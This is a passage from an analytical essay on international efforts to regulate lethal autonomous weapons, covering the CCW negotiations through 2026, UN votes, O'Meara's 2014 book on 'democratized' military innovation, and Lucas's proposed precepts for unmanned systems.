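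Marchant and colleagues wanted governments to act promptly. They cited a dilemma from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): people know too little about a technology's risks to justify restrictions before it is in use, but by the time it is in use, it often has too much commercial momentum for restrictions to work. They thought governments could still avoid this dilemma with LARs, because in 2011 there was enough information to discuss governance and a little time left to act on it.

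This is a good argument for starting to talk, but it doesn't help in choosing a rule. It also understates how much the second half of the dilemma already applied, since weapons like Phalanx had been in service for decades. Still, there was something left to regulate fifteen years later. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

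### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members took up autonomous weapons in 2014, moved the discussion to a formal group of government experts in 2017, and endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law. Guterres wanted states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots. The next month the CCW's members agreed only to spend up to 20 days over the following two years working on "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument.

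Decisions in the CCW require consensus, so any member can block one. The UN General Assembly votes, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily, but they do not oblige any state to give up a weapon. The first received 164 votes to 5 in the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023, according to WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*. The second, which set up informal talks in New York for 2025, received 161 to 3, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a 2025 vote of 156 to 5. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, so support has hardly changed since the first vote.

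The states that matter most are mostly outside this majority or lukewarm about it. In the full Assembly's vote in December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among the 15 that abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. China told the CCW in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition was so narrow that few real weapons would qualify. For example, it required that nobody be able to stop the weapon once it had started. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting.

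In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

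*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The conference began with a proposal, supported by a clear majority, to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening objectors had bracketed all its operative parts. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework convention.

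The majority then made repeated concessions. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions that Guterres had asked for were gone.

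The resulting mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, with its legal status undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably. A diplomat who attended said that a protocol "at least" remained possible. Løvold was more critical, saying that Russia and the United States can each still veto any move to binding rules in the CCW. The consensus rule does give each of them that veto.

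The CCW's consensus rule exposes a weakness in the framework option, because a single reluctant state can block a new protocol. Marchant and colleagues described an arrangement in which reluctant states can decline to ratify a protocol while the others go ahead, but CCW members must first agree by consensus to adopt it. The same procedure produced the ban on blinding lasers, but no army depended on those weapons, and the ban left states free to develop them.

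Voluntary declarations have moved faster. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Its recommended measures include legal reviews of weapons, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's directive already required much of this, so the declaration changed little for the United States.

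A separate series of summits has produced its own texts, much as synthetic biology produced competing codes. About 60 countries, not including China, endorsed the 2024 Seoul text. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both declined. Making agreements voluntary has therefore not been enough to get the main military powers to join.

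Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The landmine campaign did this in the 1990s, when governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on mines negotiated a separate ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, announced they were leaving it. All except Finland had abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons.

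## What did O'Meara's 2014 book add, and where did he stand in the early debate?

All the treaties and most of the softer agreements described so far depend on governments. O'Meara's last work on the subject, *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century* (October 2014), raises the possibility that governments no longer control who invents new weapons. The book has 123 pages in seven chapters. Besides robots, it covers nanotechnology, cyberwar, human enhancement and non-lethal weapons.

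Four of these five technologies were the themes of the 2010 McCain Conference, so O'Meara returned to the programme of his fellowship year and added nanotechnology. He also lists work in 2011 as a consultant on a study of enhanced soldiers, one of the book's topics. The book begins with the devices, in a chapter called "Gadgets and Gizmos", then covers the people who invent and use them and the consequences, intended or not. The fifth chapter reuses the phrase "contemporary governance" from his talk and his 2012 chapter, and the sixth offers suggestions for the future.

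The added technologies raise problems that robots mostly don't. George Lucas, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School and another of the 2011 article's eleven authors, sketches several in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (Lucas, 2013). An army that enhances its soldiers with drugs or other treatments has to consider whether they can freely consent, how healthy they will be after they leave, and how they will fit into civilian life. Non-lethal weapons may lead commanders to permit force where they would not have allowed shooting. Nanotechnology might do widespread environmental damage. Most hostile acts in cyberspace are closer to crime, spying or sabotage than to war.

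Widening the subject therefore makes it harder to write clear rules. The law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians and enemy soldiers, and has little to do with a drug that an army gives its own troops. Rules broad enough to cover all five technologies would have to be very general, and Marchant and colleagues had already found general principles too ambiguous for robots alone.

### "Democratized" innovation

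In the abstract of his first chapter, O'Meara suggests that innovation today may differ from past innovation because it is "democratized", meaning "available to anyone with minimal constraints". He adds that it flourishes in unregulated spaces.

For part of the explanation, O'Meara quotes the military historian Williamson Murray. According to Murray, military technology drove civilian technology from 1914 to 1989, as when armed forces pushed the development of aircraft and radio between the world wars. Since then the older pattern has returned, and civilian computing and communications drive what armies use. This matters for governance because a defence ministry can attach conditions to an invention it funds. If it buys the same sensor that goes into a consumer product, other people can buy it too, and its designers did not have to consider its military use.

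O'Meara illustrates a practical difficulty with new technologies by playfully comparing them to a genie who has just come out of the bottle and wants an answer quickly. The general who orders a technology and the politician who pays for it have the authority to decide, but they don't understand how it works. The "shamans" who do understand it are already busy with the next bottle and have hardly thought about anyone's wishes.

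O'Meara's own account of history makes the present look less unusual than the abstract suggests, because cheap technology put weapons into more hands long before computers. Following the historian John Keegan, he describes how iron, which was much easier to obtain than bronze, changed warfare. More men could afford swords, shields and helmets, so armies grew, and peoples outside the rich river valleys could challenge those who had monopolised organised war. Software is new in that anyone who obtains a targeting program can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a smith had to forge every sword.

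If the claim is right, treaties become less effective. A government could comply with a treaty without knowing what companies and amateurs on its territory were building, and an armed group could assemble a weapon without any state breaking the rules. Governments can respond with licences, export controls and criminal law, but these work best when a weapon needs something scarce. Human enhancement usually needs doctors, and much nanotechnology needs a laboratory. Malicious software may need only a computer and a skilled programmer, so "democratized" fits cyberwar better than the rest of O'Meara's list.

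It also matters whether "available" means that people can invent a weapon, obtain one or use it on a large scale. O'Meara quotes the military writer Max Boot, who argues that the fate of nations has increasingly depended on how well they harness revolutions in military affairs. On this view, success depends on the ability to organise around a technology and combine it with others. States remain much better at that than most armed groups, so rules addressed to states would still cover the largest users even if they missed many of the inventors.

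Later writers support parts of the claim. Wyatt, a researcher at RAND Australia, argues that autonomous weapons will spread more widely than other major military innovations because they require fewer resources, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. But Wyatt is mainly concerned with middle-sized powers in Southeast Asia, which are states and can sign treaties. Brad Allenby's view is closer to O'Meara's. CSPO's *The Future of Conflict*, which introduces a book by Allenby, describes terrorist groups and corporations competing for power with tools that only national governments used to have. Allenby chaired the consortium that O'Meara belonged to, so their agreement is weak evidence for the claim.

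### The argument over a ban

The debate about autonomous weapons became much more public between O'Meara's chapter and his book. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. Its announcement, *Ban "Killer Robots" Before It's Too Late* (2012), argued mainly that the weapons would lack the human qualities that help restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future crimes.

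Governments responded fairly quickly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, and the next month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. In November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the CCW's 117 member states agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014.

Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, had argued against prohibition before the campaign began. They thought lethal autonomous machines were inevitable but would arrive in small steps. In one of their examples, an armed robot scouts ahead of peacekeepers for snipers. At first it alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version, it attacks unless the operator stops it. Then, because an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, designers cut the link and leave the robot to follow its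 own program.

It is hard to say at which of these steps a ban should apply. Anderson and Waxman considered treaties banning these systems unworkable, and also ethically questionable because some of the systems might be precise enough to spare civilians. Still, they warned that Russia, China or someone else might sell a robot that shot at anyone firing a weapon, without regard for bystanders. American forces could then face an effective weapon that their own government considered illegal. Anderson and Waxman urged the United States to be less secretive and to help shape international norms before other countries settled on an unrealistic ban or on hardly any limits.

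Gradual development can also support a ban. If every step looks small, norms that develop alongside the weapons may come to permit each one, whereas an early rule would at least force governments to notice when they broke it. Such a rule would be hard to write, since governments needed more than a decade to agree even on a definition.

### Lucas's eleven precepts

Lucas opposed a ban more sharply. He called proposals for one "premature, ill timed, and ill informed", and thought they would be unenforceable and might hold back useful robots, such as disaster-relief robots. He was also impatient with the idea of giving machines a conscience. In his view, armies need robots that are safe, reliable and programmed to follow the law, and whether they are "ethical" is irrelevant.

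He took up the 2011 article's suggestion of soft law and tried to write some. His eleven precepts include the following rules:

- A lawful mission does not become unlawful because a robot replaces a person, unless the weapon or method is itself illegal.
- Armies should minimise the risks to their own personnel on justified missions, but owe their adversaries no technological equality.
- A robot may replace people if it obeys the law at least as reliably as they would in similar circumstances. If it would also reduce the danger to them and improve compliance, using it is morally required.
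- Nobody may leave the decision to attack solely to a machine, without human oversight.
- Developers must measure human performance in advance and show that the robot matches or exceeds it.
- Developers who take due care face product liability for accidents. Those who are reckless, or who falsify tests, may face prosecution for war crimes.
- Everyone who develops, buys or uses unmanned systems for military purposes must attend a seminar of at least eight hours and sign a copy of the precepts.

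The benchmarks are the most useful part because they give researchers a way to test, in a laboratory, Arkin's claim that robots could outperform soldiers. They are less convincing for proportionality, where there may be no measure of human performance to compare robots with.

Two of the other precepts could also conflict. Suppose tests showed that a robot made fewer unlawful attacks when its operator could not interfere. By Lucas's test of legal performance, the robot should then operate without interference, but the precept on human oversight would forbid this. Lucas does not say which should prevail.

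He presents the precepts as an emerging consensus, and he did take the one on oversight from ICRAC's Peter Asaro. But a person who thinks machines should never decide to kill would not accept that using such a machine could be morally required. The precept about adversaries has a different problem, because Lucas's examples are the Taliban, al-Qaeda and drug cartels, but in many wars each side believes its own cause is justified.

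In another chapter of *Robot Ethics*, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney argue that principles should come before regulations for military robots. Lucas does much the same, writing down norms first and leaving legislation to the proper authorities. This order lets people agree on a principle while they still disagree about penalties and definitions. But a government can adopt a principle and still leave much undecided, as the Pentagon did with "appropriate" human judgement in its directive.

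### Where O'Meara stood

Judging by his own words, O'Meara was among those who wanted to regulate these technologies but expected armies to adopt them. He describes a long struggle to "regulate their use", and he warns that an army that fails to keep up with new technology can suffer disastrous effects on the battlefield. Those views are hard to reconcile with a general call to stop. He also fears that humankind might be "overtaken by, and perhaps destroyed by" the unintended potential of its inventions, which is a stronger warning than anything in Lucas's precepts.

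The two men differ more clearly over how new the problem is. Lucas objects to people who call cyber conflict a "game changer" and thinks lawyers can extend familiar rules by analogy. O'Meara thinks the problem may be a real break with the past because of who can now innovate. If he is right, he has a good objection to Lucas's seminar. A defence contractor will sign the precepts to keep its contracts, but neither a terrorist nor a programmer who writes navigation software for delivery drones has a reason to attend.

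Neither the abstract nor the opening of the book takes a position on banning autonomous weapons. The 2011 article was doubtful about ICRAC's campaign, but that does not settle O'Meara's own view, because its co-authors could draw different lessons from it. The article found the existing architecture "wholly inadequate", yet Lucas, one of the co-authors, cites it to support his statement that a legal regime "already exists" to hold reckless designers and users of unmanned systems accountable. Both statements can be true, since a system can punish some wrongdoing and still govern badly, but they differ a good deal in emphasis.

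O'Meara took part in the debate mostly through talks to audiences with a professional interest in military robots. In 2010 he spoke about ethics in Denver to the trade association for unmanned vehicles. In 2012 he addressed the Pentagon symposium "Robotics: Rhetoric vs. Reality" and gave a talk on the rules of war and autonomous robots at the University of Miami's law school.

### How much influence did he have?

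The joint article had some influence on this debate. Anderson and Waxman cite it as a survey of ways countries might jointly govern lethal robots. Lucas credits "Professor Gary Marchant et al." with first suggesting the soft-law approach, and tries to carry it out in his own precepts. None of them mentions O'Meara by name, although Lucas had co-written the article with him and held a chair at the centre where O'Meara had been a fellow.

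The evidence for the influence of O'Meara's own chapter and book is much weaker. De Arimateia da Cruz (2015) gave the book a two-page review in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. The publisher's page has endorsements from Allenby, Lin, Lucas and Arkin, but all four were among his co-authors in 2011. Arkin calls it the first book he has seen that tackles "the big five technological threats all in one place". Booksellers' description of the book repeats most of Arkin's endorsement, including that phrase, but changes "the first book I've seen" to "one of the first books".

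O'Meara kept working on the subject for a few years. He presented the book's themes at Rutgers in 2015, and his résumé lists him as a confidential reviewer in 2016 for a National Research Council study of "emerging and readily available" technologies, which relates closely to his claim about democratized innovation. In 2017 and 2018 he directed a Rutgers centre for the study of emergent threats. His last listed talk on military technology, at the Australian Defence College in 2018, was titled "Who Does Your Ethics?". The résumé lists no academic publications on robots after the 2014 book. His later books are a collection of short stories and a narrative of the Irish diaspora.

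Lucas (2023) develops his approach further in *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*. He asks how the engineering, military and medical professions, whose members already have a duty to avoid recklessness and negligence, might strengthen their voluntary rules. This gives professional codes a much larger role than the 2011 article did, but it would still leave out inventors who belong to no profession.
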